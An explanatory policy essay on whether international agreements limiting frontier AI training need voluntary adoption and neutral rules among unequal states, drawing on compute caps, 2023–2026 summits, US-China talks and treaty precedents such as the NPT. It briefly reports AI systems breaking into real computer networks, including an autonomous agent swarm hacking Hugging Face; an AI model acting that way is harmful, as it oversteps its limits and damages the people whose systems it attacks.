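# Do international agreements on frontier AI need voluntary adoption and neutrality to work among unequal states?

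## What would "voluntary" and "neutral" mean in an agreement on frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build them. Since about 2023, researchers and campaigners have published proposals for states to agree to limit this work, or at least monitor it. They usually worry that governments racing each other will neglect safety and that the resulting harm would cross borders. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed these proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that most rely on a single measure, the amount of computation used to train a model.

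People disagree about whether very unequal states could keep an agreement on frontier AI, and much of the disagreement is about whether it would have to be voluntary and neutral. People use both words loosely. Their meanings are easier to sort out after establishing what the agreement would require of a state and how unequal the states are.

### What a state would be agreeing to

Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until the model does well on its training data. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶, which it labels speculative. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*,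 a brief by a panel of independent scientists, reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade.

Algorithms and data also matter, but anyone can copy them. Chips are physical objects, and frontier training needs many of them in one place, using a lot of power. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (a common unit for AI hardware), uses 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. Epoch based these estimates partly on satellite images, which illustrates how hard such sites are to hide. Horinger has only about 7% of the capacity of the biggest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

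A few companies control the supply of AI chips. According to Stanford HAI (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI compute. A government that wants to know who is training which models can therefore start with a short list of companies.

A training cap would require a state to stop anyone under its authority from training a model with more than an agreed number of FLOP, or to allow it only under supervision. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. All are below the estimated training compute of GPT-4, so even the highest would cover a model that an American company finished in 2023. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models, and one bans all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

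Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so the parties would have to keep revising the cap. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap slows progress without halting it, because developers would keep improving their data and methods within the limit.

A chip registry seems a milder demand. A state would declare how many AI chips it has, where they are and who owns them, and would update the list as chips change hands. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a related reporting scheme, in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the hardware checks for that notice before granting access. But even a bare inventory can be awkward to disclose. The Board notes that location and capacity may reveal other strategic information. An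 inventory could also expose smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A complete Chinese registry would have to include these chips, which US export controls were meant to keep out.

### How unequal the states are

In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15%. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives nearly the same shares for October 2025, with Europe at 5%. Epoch AI reports a newer estimate, dated 27 October 2026 and based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China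 makes itself.

The earlier estimate for China (15%) counted known clusters, while the later one (10%) tracks chips through trade, so the difference between them is not evidence of a decline. The US Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. Epoch AI also notes that Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, which US rules generally permit. Chinese developers can therefore use more computing power than the hardware inside China provides.

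The gap looks wider in production, though. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

The gap between the models themselves looks much smaller. Analysts usually measure it by how many months a Chinese model takes to match an American one. By Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14. For 2026 the most careful measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body. In May CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. In July CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, released in June, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December,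 which implies a gap of six months.

CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. It assumes that a model solves a task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve rising from 0 to 1, and finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results. It then looks up when American models first reached the same ability.

Other measures of the gap differ, some sharply. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index as finding that the gap "has effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by only 2.7% in March. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had overtaken Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking, and suggested that the American lead may have collapsed. But in late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible Chinese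 lag at up to nine months and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's output) among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

Part of this spread comes from who does the measuring. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro trailed by about two months rather than eight. CAISI is hardly a neutral examiner, since it belongs to one of the two rivals, but it chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public, which makes its result harder to game. Six to nine months seems a fair estimate of the gap for late 2026, though it covers only released models.

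Even a perfect count of how many months Chinese models are behind American ones would not settle how the gap would change under an agreement. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that some Chinese capability is homegrown and some derives from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips and distillation. They would rather know what the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which a count taken while both sides are racing does not measure.

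### Four grades of consent

In its weakest sense, "voluntary" describes a pledge that is not legally binding. A government or company that abandons the pledge risks, at most, damage to its reputation. The G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers is one example.

A binding treaty can be voluntary too, in the sense that each state was free to refuse it, but a state that joins must then comply and may not be free to leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets general rules for treaties, a party to a treaty with no exit clause can withdraw only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

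States may also join under economic pressure. One option in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief is to reserve large-scale compute for certified developers from participating countries. This involves no threat, but a country without a chip industry that declined to take part would be cut off from frontier AI. Its signature might reflect its outside option (what it could expect if it refused) more than its opinion of the rules. Finke expects members to press other states to sign, on the ground that the danger falls on all of humanity and not only on the states that build the systems. It probably matters whether the pressure involves withholding something new or taking away supplies a country already depends on. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* warns that suppliers can restrict or withdraw a country's access to foreign AI systems at any time.

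Last comes joining under threat of force, where a state signs because it fears an attack, say on its data centres.

The law is strictest about this last kind. Before the First World War, a victor could impose a treaty by arms and expect lawyers to regard it as valid. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 and then the UN Charter overturned that doctrine. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention now makes a treaty void if its conclusion "has been procured by the threat or use of force" in violation of the Charter's principles, in the text given by AALCO, a legal body of Asian and African governments. Article 52 therefore doesn't cover force that the Charter permits. It also concerns only how a treaty came about, so if a state threatens to strike a neighbour's data centre but doesn't ask for a signature, the law on the use of force applies and the law of treaties adds little.

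Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a training cap, India and France would not be bound by it. The two powers could still put pressure on non-parties by refusing to sell them chips, and whether economic coercion can ever invalidate a treaty remains in dispute. Article 52 of the Convention, which covers the coercion of states, mentions only force. The conference that adopted the Convention also issued a *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, which deplores the fact that states have been forced into treaties "under pressure exerted in various forms", but the declaration is separate from the Convention.

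### Four things "neutral" can mean

The plainest meaning of "neutral" is that the same rules apply to every state. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP for all states is neutral in this sense. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not, since it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest.

Neutrality can also refer to decisions. This matters more for AI than for most subjects because the cap has to be revised over time. One draft treaty in the review by Scholefield and colleagues requires the parties to meet at least once a year to reconsider the cap, and other researchers want a revision every couple of months. Even if the rules started out equal, a bloc with a majority in the deciding body could change them slightly in its own favor at each meeting.

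The neutrality of inspectors is separate from the neutrality of the rules, since impartial inspectors could enforce rules that one bloc wrote, and partisan inspectors could enforce fair ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that the parties jointly build and guard data centres, and concedes that a third party trusted by all may be hard to find.

In the most demanding sense, a neutral agreement leaves relative power unchanged. A rule can apply equally to every state and still fail this test. Suppose all states agree that no new training run may exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. If the estimate for Grok 4 is right, an American company already owns a model that took fifty times as much. A Chinese developer could not lawfully train a model with that much compute, so the cap would preserve the American lead, at least until better algorithms let others catch up within the limit. An American negotiator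 could sincerely object too, because the United States holds most of the world's AI chips and the cap would stop it from using them for larger training runs, where their number gives it the greatest advantage.

Both complaints are reasonable because whether a cap leaves the parties' positions "unchanged" depends on what would have happened without it. A freeze favors China if Huawei would otherwise have fallen further behind Nvidia, and it favors the United States if Chinese laboratories would otherwise have closed the remaining gap of a few months. The parties will disagree about which future they are giving up, so no cap is likely to look neutral in this sense to all of them.

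### What it means for an agreement to work

An agreement works if the states that matter join it, comply with it and stay in it, and if the risk falls as a result. Wide participation doesn't guarantee lower risk, because every government might sign a pledge too vague to change anything.

The states that most need to join are those that could host frontier training. Finke imagines an agreement among the NATO members and China, with a few less capable states outside. He assumes the hard case for compliance, in which no party can switch off another's data centres. The main reason to comply is then that a violation would damage a state's reputation. He adds that reputation matters most if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is not certain.

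Whether states stay in an agreement depends partly on how easily they can leave. Finke would let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because members need time to stay ahead if an outsider starts to build, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. He also thinks members are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, so an exit clause may encourage states to join and comply while binding existing members less tightly.

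The hardest thing to establish is whether the risk falls. Even if every party obeyed the compute cap, algorithms could improve enough that the permitted compute would produce the systems the cap was meant to prevent.

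## What have voluntary AI agreements between states achieved so far?

No international agreement in force limits how much compute anyone may use to train an AI model, or how many AI chips a state may own. The closest thing is a threshold in the European Union's AI Act. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and offers it in the EU must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents, but the Act does not cap training compute. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a binding treaty that opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no compute limit either.

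Nearly all other agreements between states on frontier AI since 2023 are pledges without legal force. No government seems to have joined under economic pressure or threat, so they are mostly evidence of what states do when nothing compels them.

### Bletchley, Seoul and the later summits

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU declared that the most capable models might cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and agreed to keep meeting. The United States and China both signed the declaration, but it did not commit either of them to any specific action.

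The Seoul summit of May 2024 went further. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' Seoul Declaration. Twenty-seven countries and the EU, but not China, said they would work towards shared thresholds for when a model's risks count as severe, and planned to have proposals ready for the Paris summit in February 2025. Sixteen companies, later twenty, promised to publish safety policies by then.

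The Paris summit ended without agreed thresholds, but the companies did better. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. None was Chinese, although Chinese developers had also made the pledge. This is about the best evidence of compliance from the summits, but it is modest because each company wrote its own policy, and even a weak policy would fulfil the pledge.

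Support from the two leading powers has been inconsistent. China signed the final statement at the Paris summit, but the United States refused. In New Delhi in February 2026, both were among the more than eighty countries that signed a declaration with no concrete commitments.

The technical work has lasted better than the declarations. Governments that had set up AI testing institutes formed a network after Seoul, and it still exists under a new name. Bletchley led to a regular scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection by scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao picks two of that report's concerns, AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological misuse, as the subjects the United States and China most need to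 discuss.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

Two declarations followed in the autumn of 2026, after a run of incidents in which AI systems broke into real computer networks. On 21 September the leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The signers included Germany, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. By the next day 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

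Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies as signers at launch. A day later, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI, which had been on the first list.

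*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the call, but Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Some of the companies that train the strongest models therefore accepted the text, but the two governments with authority over most frontier training did not.

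Some of the commitments are specific enough for outsiders to check. Developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation. The signers also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

The declaration's other commitments are looser. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", so a company could refuse an evaluator and still claim to have kept its word. The signers commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards, but each country's own authorities set or recognise those standards, so a government without any has nothing to enforce. On serious incidents, the signers "recognize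 the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The declaration sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks teeth.

The published versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ slightly. The Élysée and Dutch versions include verification among the areas where the signers want immediate results, but the Canadian version omits it. This may be a drafting slip, since no specific commitment depends on the word, but verification is the item a binding agreement would need most.

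### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. The official talks then lapsed. Xiao and colleagues write that Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. But Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that the idea was discussed that month but not formalised.

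It became formal in September, during a dispute between the two countries over AI. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. China called the accusation groundless. On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and said that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi's state visit to Washington began three days later.

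Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results, with AI seventh. The two governments agreed to hold an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical, except that it calls AI "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name. The same visit produced tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Neither list links the AI item to trade, so there is no sign that either side used economic pressure to get it.

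Neither government has to report any particular incident. Bessent has said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

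Earlier direct lines between the two countries have not always worked. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. They also quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who thinks the channel is easily achievable but doubts that the two governments will use it effectively, and notes that it excludes the private sector. That seems a serious gap, since a company will usually be the first to know that its model has done something dangerous. The Paris Call has the opposite problem, since it includes several of the companies but neither of the two governments.

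The November understanding on military AI is vaguer still. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes two versions of the promise. One is that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other is that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might not. The press reports rest on Bessent's account, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so even a strict reading would not limit AI training.

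### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of forty experts who assess the evidence and report every year but don't recommend policies. It doesn't cover military AI. (The panel is separate from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which wrote the brief on verification.) The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to all member states. The first is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

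Neither body can require a state to do anything, but the United States still opposed the panel. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The call has no legal force, and the states that negotiate the framework would decide what it requires.

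### The American and Chinese positions

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, objects that too many efforts by international bodies have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

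Trump's argument against stronger AI regulation is mainly about competition with China. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that he has claimed stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States, and has repeatedly said that whichever nation leads in AI "wins". His tone softened during the autumn, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

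China presents itself as a supporter of global AI rules. Xi announced its *Global AI Governance Initiative* in October 2023. The initiative holds that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It supports discussion at the UN of an international institution to govern AI, and China has since proposed an AI organisation. But the initiative also opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold back other countries' AI, which in practice means US chip controls. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 for a slowdown that would keep those controls in place, the Chinese foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.

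Both governments worry about how rules would affect their relative power. Washington fears losing its lead, and Beijing, as Lim and Kok report, has objected to measures that might restrict its ability to catch up. A promise to exchange warnings raises neither concern, because it applies equally to both sides, needs no outside inspector and doesn't change how many chips each side has. That may be why the two governments could accept it while arguing about stolen technology, though the promise also required very little of them.

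### Low demands or first steps?

Voluntary agreements may attract members because they require so little. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from a British research programme on development and diplomacy, argues in their favour that having no built-in penalty for non-compliance makes it easier to attract participants.

The signatures partly fit the idea that states sign more readily when they commit to less. The United States and China both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, which committed them to almost nothing. Twenty countries signed the September call at once, in which leaders mostly made demands of companies and of the UN's members as a whole. Six countries, and then nine, signed the Paris Call, in which governments made some promises of their own. Germany, Spain and Singapore signed the September call but were not on the early lists for the Paris Call. These numbers are small,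 though, and the Paris Call is still open to new signatures.

The United States signed neither the 2025 Paris statement, which would have required nothing of it, nor the Paris Call, which would have required very little, so heavy demands do not explain its refusals. Governments may care about a non-binding text because others can cite it later when they draft binding rules. If so, asking for less will not always persuade the most important states to join.

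The other reading is that small agreements build the trust that larger ones need. The strongest evidence for it is the series of understandings between the United States and China. In 2024, under Biden, the two countries agreed on the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. In June 2026 Sun, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, suggested extending that principle to other strategic weapons. Five months later, if Bessent's account is right, Trump and Xi had agreed to something broader than Sun suggested. The informal understanding therefore seems to have survived a change of US president and then expanded.

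It is less clear whether trust had anything to do with it. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that substance will come "only after mutual trust is built". Sun told them that the incident channel doesn't require trust first, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. The timing supports Sun's view, since the agreement came less than three weeks after the distillation accusations. Fear would explain this sequence about as well as trust would. In July an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and incidents like that give rivals a reason to talk even if they think little of each other.

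No state has accepted a binding limit, so we cannot tell from the record how states would behave under one. Attending a dialogue is little evidence of whether a government would stop a training run when its rival might secretly continue its own. The absence of a cap is also not good evidence that states would refuse one, because the drafters of these texts wanted signatures and left out whatever might have deterred some states from signing. The incident channel could provide somewhat better evidence fairly soon. If an American or Chinese model causes serious damage in the other country, the government of the model's home country will have to choose between sending an embarrassing warning and staying silent in the hope that nobody traces the model.

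## Did earlier treaties among unequal states depend on free consent and neutral rules?

States have accepted binding limits on technologies other than AI, often in treaties with much stronger or weaker states. Finke surveys a range of these treaties as precedents. Three of them dealt with inequality in different ways. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the strongest states privileges, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave poorer states easier terms, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 assigned each member a quota.

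### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Every other state, including India, which first tested a device in 1974, can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

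Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear states promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections of all their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over weapons or help others build them, but they don't have to accept any inspections under the treaty. In exchange, the non-nuclear states get a recognised right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of help with it. Article V also offers them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers hoped to use to dig canals, at a price that excludes research costs. All parties agree to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline, and all five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons.

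The terms are hard to change because an amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states. Each member of the atomic energy agency's board can also veto an amendment, but only while it sits on the board.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty isn't neutral in its rules, decisions or inspections, but about 190 states have joined it. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, explains why they joined by how much each had to give up.

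The treaty itself gave some states enough reason to sign. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco were at peace with their neighbours, and signing gave them access to American fuel for research reactors. Sweden had more to lose. Its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States in 1963 that Sweden could develop nuclear weapons quite easily, and that the choice would depend on whether West Germany got them. Sweden therefore had a reason to accept a treaty that also bound West Germany.

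The United States already protected Norway through NATO, but other states needed more persuading. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction there and promised to keep its troops in the country. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty after American mediation and financial help. In 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States also assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders, but Russia annexed Crimea twenty years later.

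Some states held out. Brazil, Argentina and South Africa waited decades, and Israel, India and Pakistan have never signed.

Verdier models the decision as an arms race between two rivals. A state that gives up nuclear weapons while its rival builds them loses z, which is larger the fiercer the rivalry. If it arms as well, it only pays the building cost, c. The superpowers offer it a reward a for joining and threaten it with a sanction d for refusing. Joining then yields a − z and refusing yields −c − d, so the state joins if

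a + d ≥ z − c.

The formula adds the reward and the sanction together, so a large reward or an equally large threat could lead a state to sign, and the list of parties doesn't show how freely any of them joined. The formula also suggests why the founders made separate deals. An equal offer would have had to be generous enough for the most reluctant state they wanted, and most countries would have signed for much less.

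### Did the superpowers impose it?

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) argues that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty needed both consent and coercion. Most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and complied willingly. A few wanted the bomb regardless, and if they had got it, other states would have had less reason to hold back. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore colluded to stop those few. They could manage this only because so few states needed coercing.

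Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at other states' expense. Each superpower also needed the other's restraint, since a country under pressure from one could otherwise have turned to the other for help. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s but still hoped to gain by letting selected allies acquire nuclear weapons. Then France and China acquired the bomb and became much more difficult allies, which changed the superpowers' minds. Data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke its rules supported the theory, Coe and Vaynman found.

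The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes the motive in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). Nuti thinks the superpowers cooperated because each could now destroy the other, and because Moscow feared a nuclear West Germany far more than it worried about China. One Soviet diplomat said that "the treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany). Nuti also finds the enforcement patchy. Moscow did not criticise India's test in 1974, when West Germany was already safely inside the treaty. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington needed Pakistan and temporarily set aside its objections to the Pakistani nuclear programme.

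Another objection is that weaker states helped to write the treaty. The dissertation *Into the bargain* calls cooperation between the superpowers "necessary but not sufficient". The treaty needed wide support to be legitimate, and Latin American countries were already negotiating their own nuclear-free zone, so states without the bomb could insist on some of their preferences. According to *The Nuclear Club*, the treaty's terms included the right of groups of states to ban nuclear weapons from their regions.

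These objections weaken the claim that the superpowers colluded consistently, but Verdier's cases still show that the same treaty had both willing members and pressured ones. It seems doubtful that the pressure came from a settled policy, because it depended on what else each superpower wanted that year.

The treaty has lasted, though not to everyone's satisfaction. It originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of the parties could extend it for all of them. In 1995 they made it permanent. *A subtle call to greatness* describes how the American delegation outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states to secure the extension without conditions. States that had accepted a lower status for a generation now had it indefinitely unless they withdrew.

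Only North Korea has left the NPT. It gave notice in 1993, reversed the decision before the notice ran out, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. Many parties don't recognise the withdrawal. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that the latest review conference deadlocked over Iran in May, after those of 2015 and 2022 had deadlocked over other regional issues. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found the parties divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, which make up most of the original bargain. Members evidently resent the terms but stay, probably because leaving would be worse for them.

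### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators and aerosol cans until scientists linked them to damage to the ozone layer. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every UN member later ratified it. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010.

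Those two dates reflect unequal rules, which this time favored the weaker members. Poorer countries got later deadlines, and richer ones paid into a fund to help them switch to substitutes. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) counts this concern for equity among the reasons the protocol succeeded.

The protocol also banned trade in CFCs between parties and non-parties. India at first refused to join because it planned to make and use more CFCs. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India signed in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and the parties were promising to help pay for its phase-out. India joined under economic pressure and with promised compensation, though nobody threatened it with force.

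The economist Scott Barrett treats the Montreal Protocol as the model of a self-enforcing treaty, one whose terms make it worthwhile to join and to comply. Treaties need this quality because they are voluntary. No state has to join, and no world authority can reliably make a member comply (Barrett, *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, 1999). In the formal theory, a treaty with n members holds together only if each member does at least as well inside it as it would by leaving while the other n − 1 carry on. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the theory to infectious disease, calls this condition internal stability.

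Countries need an extra incentive to protect the ozone layer, because a country that keeps using CFCs still benefits when others stop. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 10, and that its own cuts spare it harm worth 2. Giving them up would leave it 8 worse off, so it would rather leave the cuts to others. Now suppose that treaty members refuse to trade with outsiders, and that losing access to each member's market costs a country 1. (The numbers are invented, and they ignore trade among the countries still outside.) Each new member then raises the cost of staying out. With three members, a country that stays out loses 3 in trade, which is still less than it would lose by joining. With more than eight members, it is better off joining. If the fund covers 4 of the 10, it is better off joining once there are more than four members.

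A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders may not believe the threat. Barrett thinks they believed this one because the parties had a selfish reason to carry it out. Without the ban, CFC factories could move to non-parties and sell their products back, a problem known as leakage. The parties would then bear the cost of the phase-out with little benefit to the ozone layer.

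Barrett also argues that the most serious cheating a member would plausibly attempt is to act as if it had never joined. If a punishment is severe enough to keep states from staying out, a milder one will deal with smaller violations. When Russia threatened to miss its targets, the other parties hinted at trade restrictions, and the hint worked.

As Barrett notes, the fund moved the problem of getting states to pay for a shared benefit to the rich countries, which now had to be relied on for payments as well as for their own cuts. The payments also make the trade bans look fairer. A ban on trade with a poor country that can't afford the substitutes would be hard to defend without an offer to cover its costs.

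The Montreal Protocol's record isn't perfect. In the 2010s, atmospheric measurements revealed new emissions of one CFC, mostly from eastern China. Ozone depletion was also unusually easy to solve. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points to agreed science, available substitutes, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries, so that some influential states would have acted alone.

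### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships at great expense. In 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to limit the total tonnage of their largest warships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The five countries scrapped some ships and cancelled others under construction. They started no new battleships for a decade, except two that the treaty allowed Britain.

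Japan joined without any threat of force, but its negotiators had asked for 70% of the American tonnage, which the navy's planners thought they needed to defend home waters. American codebreakers had read the negotiators' instructions and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60%. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, accepted that figure partly because Japan could not hope to win a shipbuilding race against the United States. In return, the Americans and the British promised not to strengthen their bases in places such as Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong.

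Many Japanese officers took the ratio as an insult. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller warships. That November an ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had pushed it through. By 1934 opponents of the limits dominated the navy. Japan demanded parity, failed to get it, and gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. One party's notice ended the treaty for everyone, so it lapsed at the end of 1936.

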